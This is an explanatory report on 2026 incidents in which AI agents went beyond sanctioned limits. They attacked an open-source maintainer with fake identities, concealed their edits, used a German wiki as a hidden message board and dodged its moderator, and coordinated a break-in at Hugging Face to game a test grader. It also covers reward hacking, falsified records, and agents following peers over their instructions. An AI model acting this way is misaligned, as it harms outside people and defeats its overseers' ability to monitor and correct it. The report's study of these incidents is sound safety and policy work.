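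AISI found 19 distinct actions that went beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. It also sent people files directly and planted instructions meant for their AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, although it says the margin was narrow in several cases. AISI discovered the activity on July 28 through an alert about unusual network traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour.

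None of the agents in Anthropic's four incidents tried to conceal what it had done, but the agent in the UK did. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%, but the models differed widely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, which leaves one for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the other five models.

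| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

For Mythos 5 alone, the interval is about 11% to 35%. Neither figure can be applied to ordinary use, because the filters were off and some of the tasks were faulty.

The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, but some were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. So the UK trials include a small amount of unplanned coordination through such traces, which Shkolnikov calls stigmergy. In Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 used most of a very long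 run to get one account and publish one package. An agent that finds a working account can skip much of that work without being any more skilled.

### Faulty tests or faulty models

In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. There are good reasons for this view. The agents had instructions to hack and false information about where they were, and closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents. In some of the UK runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks that describing this as AI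 "going rogue" obscures the human decisions that made it possible.

By September Anthropic had changed its view and called the models' actions misaligned. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. Anthropic had been optimistic partly because the research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

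The best evidence against blaming the tests alone is that different models behaved differently in similar conditions. The UK results suggest this, but they are not a clean comparison because they cover seven models on two networks and some of the prompts were faulty. Anthropic ran more systematic simulations. It built exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about a third, and Sonnet 5 in 12%. In software and data tasks unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to cross its sandbox boundary in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

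Training can also produce the difference. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and where only accepting failure was rewarded. The company released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. Biased reasoning was scored from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. A later experiment with a broader set of such tasks lowered the score to about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic found no single root cause, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that any model would have done the same.

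AISI's researchers tested the same question on the UK incident (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They returned to the point just before the agent submitted its malicious code and edited the summary it kept of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue, with simulated responses from the internet. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered, after about four edits, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When allowed to continue, it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

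This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous statement stopped the model from uploading its package. The difference may be due to where the statements were placed. Anthropic put its statement in the result immediately before the model's next action, while the AISI edits were in a long summary, which the momentum effect would make easier to override.

Models other than Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found it in six of the seven models they compared, including two from OpenAI, although it was clear in only three when they used a simpler question about whether the maintainer was real. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that similar behavior in models from several developers suggests the problem is hard to fix, since the companies have strong commercial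 reasons to eliminate it.

All of these follow-up experiments took place in simulations, so a model that said its environment was fake was right. In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they had said the environment was fake, and the software that ran the exercises was designed to provoke bad behavior. The rates are therefore a poor guide to what the models would do on a real network. Simulations can also make a model look better behaved than it really is. Järviniemi and colleagues think the recent Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it noticed it was being evaluated.

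The agents could reach real systems because the tests were faulty or permissive, but the models' dispositions explain much of what they did there. AISI (2026) likewise treats alignment as one contributing cause, to be addressed alongside better security and monitoring. Isolation is the more reliable remedy in a test, but it helps less when an agent needs internet access for its ordinary job and its owner has not listed everything it mustn't touch. Anthropic considers these behaviors unlikely when nobody has told a model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for attacks like these, but the sandbox results suggest that models are also willing to cross boundaries to finish tasks other than hacking.

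### METR's investigation

In September Anthropic announced a signed agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. METR was to have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who could share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

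Two other METR publications from the autumn are easy to confuse with this investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for that assessment, though METR was free to say so. If the findings of the incident investigation are similarly redacted, outsiders may be unable to check METR's conclusions.

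Most of what is known so far about these runs comes from the organisations that conducted the tests or made the models. But Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can examine how the model justified continuing.

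## The German wiki that OpenAI agents used as a message board

In the UK trials, a few agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI agents did something similar on a much larger scale. They used DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, to pass one another answers to test questions. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, and the agents made thousands within six weeks. OpenAI meant these agents only to read the web, unlike the agents on Moltbook, whose owners had signed them up to post there.

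### From the first edits to the last

The agents were working on timed research tasks with several rounds, which required looking up obscure facts online. Some questions concerned American statistics, such as construction wages or the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes the tasks as a test of web research. The questions fit that description better than the suggestion in Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) that OpenAI was probably testing hacking ability.

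Willison's timeline begins on May 11, when agents posted test edits on another old wiki. On May 24 they started leaving lists of links on DseWiki. A human moderator noticed on June 2 and cleaned up what looked like spam. Activity surged on June 16, and over the following week the agents made about 13,000 edits, or one every 47 seconds on average. Activity stopped on June 22, except for a last burst on a different topic on July 1 and 2.

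According to Hesse (2026), in *OpenAI reagiert auf „Wiki Incident“ und kündigt neue KI-Regeln an*, the agents at times created about 400 pages a day while an administrator deleted about 100. On June 19, one agent noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and posted a warning that named a backup page. Agents began making copies with names starting with ZZZ, which someone deleting pages alphabetically would reach last.

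An agent worked out the moderator's method from its effects and told the others how to avoid it, which goes beyond reposting whatever a moderator removes, as ordinary spam software can do. The agents were protecting the store of answers, which could outlast any of them. Deleting the pages did not threaten the agents themselves, whose runs were going to end soon anyway.

### Why separate runs gained from a shared page

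The wiki gave the agents a shared memory that nobody at OpenAI had designed. Each agent was on its own run and had no built-in way to learn what the others had found, even though many runs faced the same questions. If a fact takes ten minutes to find and one agent posts it, every later agent that reads the page has almost ten more minutes for the rest of its task.

It is less obvious why an agent would spend its own limited time writing. One reason is probably that agents also posted requests, and an agent could benefit if another replied before its time ran out. Training may also have reinforced the habit. Willison suspects that training taught the model which wiki to visit, which would explain how so many agents found the same obscure site, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

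The agents mostly exchanged answers, links and solutions to technical problems that helped them finish their tasks. They also traded advice on getting round OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. Some posts discussed attacking the wiki itself or impersonating its moderators. Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, which made the case public on September 4, reports that the researchers found attempts to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, considered this attempted hacking, but OpenAI disagreed.

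In *Import AI 472*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) worries that such channels could help AI systems form collectives and develop goals of their own, which he calls a new source of risk. The messages on DseWiki are good evidence that such channels could help agents form collectives, since agents on separate runs pooled their work without being told to. They are much weaker evidence that agents would develop their own goals, because these agents cheated and hid to complete the tasks OpenAI had given them.

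### How many edits and how many agents

Published counts differ mainly because they cover different things. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* gives the researchers' figures of about 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki and about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, which is consistent with the researchers' count. Ars Technica attributes all 18,000 posts to DseWiki, which appears to be a mistake. About three quarters of the DseWiki edits came in the week beginning June 16.

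Ars Technica also reports that agents gave themselves 3,700 distinct names. The number of agents may differ, because one agent could use several names and several agents could choose the same one. There were about five posts per name on average, so the traffic did not come from a handful of very active accounts, as much of Moltbook's did.

### How outsiders found it

After the attack on Hugging Face, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and colleagues Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen began searching the internet for traces of other agents. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of website such agents might be able to write to. One suggestion was early wikis, so they checked those with a script and found DseWiki in late August, two months after the surge.

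The moderator had deleted much of the material, so the researchers rebuilt the pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They recognised the writers as AI agents by their speed and their intense focus on the kind of technical question that companies use to test models.

Several clues linked the agents to OpenAI. About half of them used names that suggested a connection, such as "OpenAIResearcher", though this is weak evidence by itself because anyone can type a name. The server logs were more useful. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The logs also contained visits linked to OpenAI. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly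 used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after some of these visits, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. The attribution rested on these clues together until September 5, when OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

The researchers still had only the agents' posts to work from. OpenAI holds the chains of thought, which might show whether the agents understood that they were breaking a rule. But chains of thought may become less useful as evidence. The same week, OpenAI released a new model, Astra, whose chain of thought had revealed substantially less about possible misbehavior than its predecessor's in OpenAI's own tests. Outsiders don't need the developer's permission to examine the traces that agents leave on other people's websites.

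### The search for other sites

Within hours of the report, other people began looking for more traces of the agents. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, gave the researchers' data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes the work of Swarmchasers, a volunteer group he belongs to. The volunteers soon found likely traces on at least 14 websites. Most consisted of a handful of posts, and much of the activity had not been confirmed or traced to a company.

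On September 9, Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six individuals and groups in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. All the investigators they spoke to agreed that the agents had used more than ten other sites. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, had counted 18, and Von Arx's group had tallied credible finds on 23, though Von Arx said, "We have no idea how much is out there." The investigators looked for text identical to that on DseWiki and posted at about the same time, for matching user names, and for work on the same obscure questions. These methods can find only agents that resemble the ones already known, so a different group could easily go unnoticed.

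The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and wikis about board games and puzzles. Agents made close to 30 edits to the chemistry wiki between May and July. Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) that agents exchanged more than 100 messages about an Iowa cancer task on some text-sharing sites. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, also found that agents had collected access keys that other people had left exposed online, then used them to query an FBI site for public crime statistics.

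The researchers believe that these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents had their own message board inside OpenAI's systems. The agents on the wikis already had permission to read the web, so they did not need to break out of a sandbox to reach it. They had been assigned to look things up, whereas the agents in Anthropic's incidents and the UK trials had instructions to hack, which may explain what those agents did.

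The known damage is small. Satter and Seetharaman consider the behavior closer to spam than to hacking. DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, according to Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts that site and five of the other affected wikis. Leitner would not blame the AI and held "the people and organizations behind it" responsible.

### Who knew, and when

OpenAI has not said when it learned what its agents were doing. If the researchers are right about the visits, some employees knew by June 22, more than ten weeks before the report came out. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Both accounts can be true, since the employees who stopped the runs may not have told anyone senior at the time. But if OpenAI stepped in on June 22, it didn't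 stop all the activity, because agents were editing the wiki again nine days later.

Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity and met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Willison called this denial quite narrow. He also found a cover-up hard to understand, since the evidence was on public websites.

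Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces OpenAI's statement of September 5. OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it the day after it began working with Hugging Face. It said it had considered the "wiki incident" an instance of misalignment similar to ones already described in its research publications, and that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such events.

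This defence has some merit, since the harm was minor and OpenAI had already published early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. But a general account of a model's tendencies does not help someone whose website is filling up with its posts. According to Leitner, OpenAI had still not contacted him by September 9. Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios that the company should have reported the incident immediately. He also said that he and his co-authors had not expected such plainly misaligned behavior so soon.

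### What OpenAI had to report

No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like these. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

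European law is stricter, but how it applies here is unclear. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules for such models. Nolan gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. OpenAI has also signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that a wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into either category.

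On September 7 the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether the company met any deadline that applied. A report to a regulator also doesn't help the owner of an affected website unless someone passes it on.

On September 16 OpenAI published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six other cases. Under this voluntary scheme, any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, set out the timing:

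| Track | When OpenAI says it will publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | within six business days |
| Minor investigation | within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | later, with no fixed deadline reported |

An incident like the one on DseWiki might well end up on the slowest track because it involved many websites with different owners. OpenAI says it may issue a first notice before an investigation ends, which would help, but it has not promised to. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if others overrule them. But according to the Reuters sources, executives were among those keeping the wiki incident quiet.

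The six cases suggest that the wiki was not an isolated lapse. In one, agents working together uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting sites so that other agents could retrieve it, despite instructions to use only local files. In another, a model searched GitHub for exposed access keys and invented earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. An unreleased model kept summaries of its own work, and OpenAI found 27 in which it had written instructions to ignore its developers' messages. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, eleven months before the public heard about it. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told them that models had advanced faster than the company expected, but that it could also improve some things internally.

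### The European Commission's inquiries

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI rules on August 2. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the office's first requests to AI developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The incidents at issue are the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models, not the wiki.

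By December 6 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to do so, possibly in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If it finds a breach of the rules, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

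The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research activities. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents because they happened while the companies were testing models. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that view, a company may be at fault for misjudging an experiment's risks to outsiders even if the experiment itself is exempt.

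The lawyers' argument is strongest for research whose effects stay inside the laboratory. It is harder to defend once agents reach other people's systems, because the owner of a hacked database suffers the same harm whether the agent came from a test or a finished product. A broad exemption would also leave the law unable to cover tests in which developers switch off safeguards to see what a model can do. These are arguments about what the law should cover, however, and the exemption may still protect the companies.

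The Commission also wants to know whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. The answer for the wiki is at least partly public, because its host, Leitner, lives in Austria.

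## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

While some OpenAI agents were trading answers on DseWiki, others had set up a message board inside the company's research systems. In July 2026, about 700 of them used such a board to break into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. This is the best documented case of agents doing harm together, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have all published accounts, and the investigators could read the agents' messages and chains of thought.

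### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. Each task names a program and a known flaw in it, and the agent must use that flaw to extract a flag. It is hard to tell in advance whether an attacker can use a given flaw, so the test includes some tasks that agents have no legitimate way to complete. ExploitGym's designers estimate that these make up 30–40% of the total.

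OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without internet access. The agents still needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal server, which ran a product called Artifactory and was connected to the internet. The filters that stop public models from hacking were off, as in the tests at Anthropic and AISI.

About 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to work persistently and to collaborate with other agents. Some of the agents had budgets large enough to run for days.

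### The first message board

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 traces the first board to training runs in May. On May 12 an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on the Artifactory server asking for it. The next day other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they didn't have to break into anything. By May 26 agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server, partly thanks to tips on the board.

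On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. They ran their own commands on it until their traffic knocked it offline on July 4. OpenAI's security staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw and removed the shared login. The rebuild also erased the message board, although that wasn't its purpose. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7.

A new board appeared within a day, although nothing was left of the old one for agents to read. OpenAI had trained the research model while the old board existed, and the training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, so the model itself had probably learned the habit. In *What Happened*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI patched the server but kept training the models that had used the board. Deleting agents' notes or revoking their passwords does not remove a habit learned in training.

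### From a call for help to a break-in

On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and asked other agents for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

On July 9, agents took over a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and this gave them easier access to the internet. The next day one of them, 38148c, found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online, and posted them. Early on July 11, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose internal files, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work and joined in. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face production server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access to several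 clusters of machines. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, most of them on a single day.

The attack had already faded when Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. The outside investigators suspect that an external process killed these runs, but they don't know what it was. OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack, so it can't have stopped the runs in response to it.

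The remaining agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems, where their activity set off an alert on July 19. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so while dealing with an intrusion. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

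### The outside investigation

Most of what is known about how the agents worked together comes from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

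OpenAI gave the researchers about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the likely author of 99.

They concluded that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Among the 533 agents that were active on the board at the attack's height and had been there for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined. Few agents held back once they were part of the group, but this does not mean that 90% of OpenAI's agents would attack a company if they had the chance. The 1,200 were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, and most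 of them had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat.

OpenAI had the right to redact anything that was not public. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. OpenAI allowed them only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their judgment calls, though they stand by their conclusions. The agreement did not cover the first message board, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effect of training or the quality of OpenAI's response, so the evidence on those subjects is mainly OpenAI's own account.

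The way the investigators read the transcripts is a bigger problem for accuracy. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far too much for three people to read in six days. So the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators caught no deliberate lies but weren't confident that they would have noticed them. The counts of behavior are therefore approximate.

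### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and handed over its work. The new agent called itself PHASEONE[big] (the bracketed text replaces part of the name that OpenAI redacted). It wrote in its chain of thought that it should delegate instead of doing everything itself, then sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up about 20% of all assignments on July 9, about 5% by July 11, and about 10% over the time it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with it.

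PHASEONE[big] was influential, but it didn't command the group. About nine in ten assignments came from other agents. Other coordinators, including JAN183411, directed the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents took separate "lanes" such as searching for credentials or getting deeper into the network. Shutting down PHASEONE[big] alone would probably not have stopped the agents.

The agents developed rules to avoid ruining one another's work. An agent could call a HOLD on an action, claim a job, or VETO a plan. In one team, only agent B was supposed to write to a shared store. When B's file disappeared and B didn't answer, agent D announced a countdown, waited for any veto, and then put in its own copy. B later thanked D. The rules worked less well when agents were in a hurry. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead.

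Nobody could enforce a hold, which led to quarrels. One agent complained that another had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking a queue they both needed. Another found that someone had overwritten its team's code despite a hold, and suspected a reckless or hostile agent. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. By the end of July 13, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. Newcomers to the board also adopted the practice.

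Some agents also risked their own tasks for the group. Certain experiments could crash the run of any agent that tried them, so PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents whose budgets had nearly run out. One volunteer tried to force its own system to restart and never posted again. Another, KAM1196A, promised to take down the program it needed for its task, then tried to delay. A recruiter urged it to keep its word, saying the result would save "hundreds". KAM1196A wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it seems to have gone ahead.

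The agents often described this as helping their "peers" or the "collective". Wijk and colleagues saw little free-riding, and agents usually joined shared projects without working out whether their own tasks would benefit. But several volunteers believed they would fail anyway, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

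### What the group could do that one agent could not

An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so an agent working alone never sees how the grading software treats that answer. With the message board, an agent about to finish could leave behind a small program that reported on the grader to the other agents. Most of these attempts failed, but one revealed the start of the command that launched the grader. A lone agent could not have learned this in the same way, even with more time, unless it had a memory that outlasted the run.

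The agents also built altered, solvable versions of many of the test programs but never managed to substitute them for the real ones. They maintained shared tools for reaching the internet. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified on a small scale, apparently to deceive the automated grader rather than people.

With projects like these in mind, Wijk and colleagues judged that the group had probably achieved more than any single agent could. Nobody has tested this by giving one agent the same total budget. The investigators also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped. Agents wasted effort on bad theories. For example, some predicted from very few observations when their systems would next restart, and others rushed their plans to be ready for restarts that never came. By July 13 the group had still not found a general way to fool the grader.

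In the attack on Hugging Face, individual agents made the key discoveries, and other agents learned of them through the board. One agent, 38148c, supplied the credentials and the first way in, although it had started looking for credentials because of a request on the board. A single persistent agent might have broken in alone, but it probably would not have moved as fast or got as far.

### Why the effort gained no score

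Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face hoping to find records of other test runs that would show how the test's grader worked. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it said the models had broken in to steal the answers to the test, but they could already generate the correct flag for any task, having worked out how within hours of finding one another. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended flaw, so from then on they worked mostly on fooling this second check.

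The investigators' analysis agents classified the reasons 100 agents had for joining during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 joined for access to the grader or information about it, and 89 for solutions or records of other attempts. The grader was the main reason for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The two reasons are hard to separate, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications, so theft of answers remains part of the explanation.

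OpenAI's version of the grader had no second check. It tested only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they generated on the first night, without days of work or a break-in at another company.

If the agents had known this, they might well have submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone. OpenAI would then have recorded excellent scores on a test its models had not really passed. A grader that checks only the answer will miss cheating, but these agents cheated on a larger scale because they expected a stricter grader. Stricter grading may not be enough if a task is impossible and the agent has no acceptable way to give up.

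### OpenAI's four causes

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns of behavior that contributed to the attack.

**Reward hacking** means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. During training, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, so this made similar behavior more likely. OpenAI later reviewed the chains of thought from one training run and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often as the run went on.

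**Persistence on impossible tasks** has the clearest quantitative evidence. No OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. More than 198 tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so models may have "solved" some of the others through a flaw other than the intended one, which would help explain why ExploitGym's designers gave a higher estimate. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets used the board more, though they had more time to find it.

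Unauthorised communication probably grew out of authorised communication. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work using an official tool, and believes this taught them to look for other channels when the tool was switched off. During the same training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication hardly changed, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

The fourth is **taking goals from peers**. One agent was preparing to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it. Cases like this show that agents followed one another into the attack, but we can't tell from a log what each would have done without the message. Experiments on peer influence are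 better suited to answering that.

This account is plausible, and Wijk and colleagues support much of it, but it is OpenAI's own explanation, given after the attack. The trends in training show that several bad habits were present or growing before the attack, but not how much each contributed to it. OpenAI could learn more by training similar models without one of the suspected causes.

The missing safeguards also mattered. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and harness from its public products, and the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that an agent's instructions can strongly affect whether it compromises infrastructure. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the prompt its agents received.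 According to the investigators, the prompt clearly told the agents to use only the specified flaw, so they knew they were breaking the rules of the test. Outsiders can't tell whether it also warned them against harming other people's systems.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI trains for persistence and teamwork, and it concedes that broken tasks are hard to eliminate from training on such a large scale. The agents on DseWiki also cheated and communicated without permission, although nobody had asked them to hack anything.

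### Agents that hesitated or refused

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One saw others taking over Hugging Face's servers and wrote that this was "clearly unethical. We won't." Other agents took part but ruled out some actions. One had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided that doing so was too great an ethical risk, but it kept exploring with stolen credentials. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop others from moving private data.

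In another case, an agent wanted to email the real owner of a dataset and ask for access. It asked the board for consent because it was worried that the email might be manipulative. Another agent vetoed the idea, objecting to misleading a person, and the first agent obeyed. The veto apparently came from 38148c, the agent that had found the first way into Hugging Face.

Agents rarely acted on such scruples. One wrote that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

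No agent warned a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead. The refusals had almost no effect on the attack, because agents that quietly quit did little to slow the hundreds that continued. A single warning to OpenAI's staff might have ended the attack days earlier.

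### The damage

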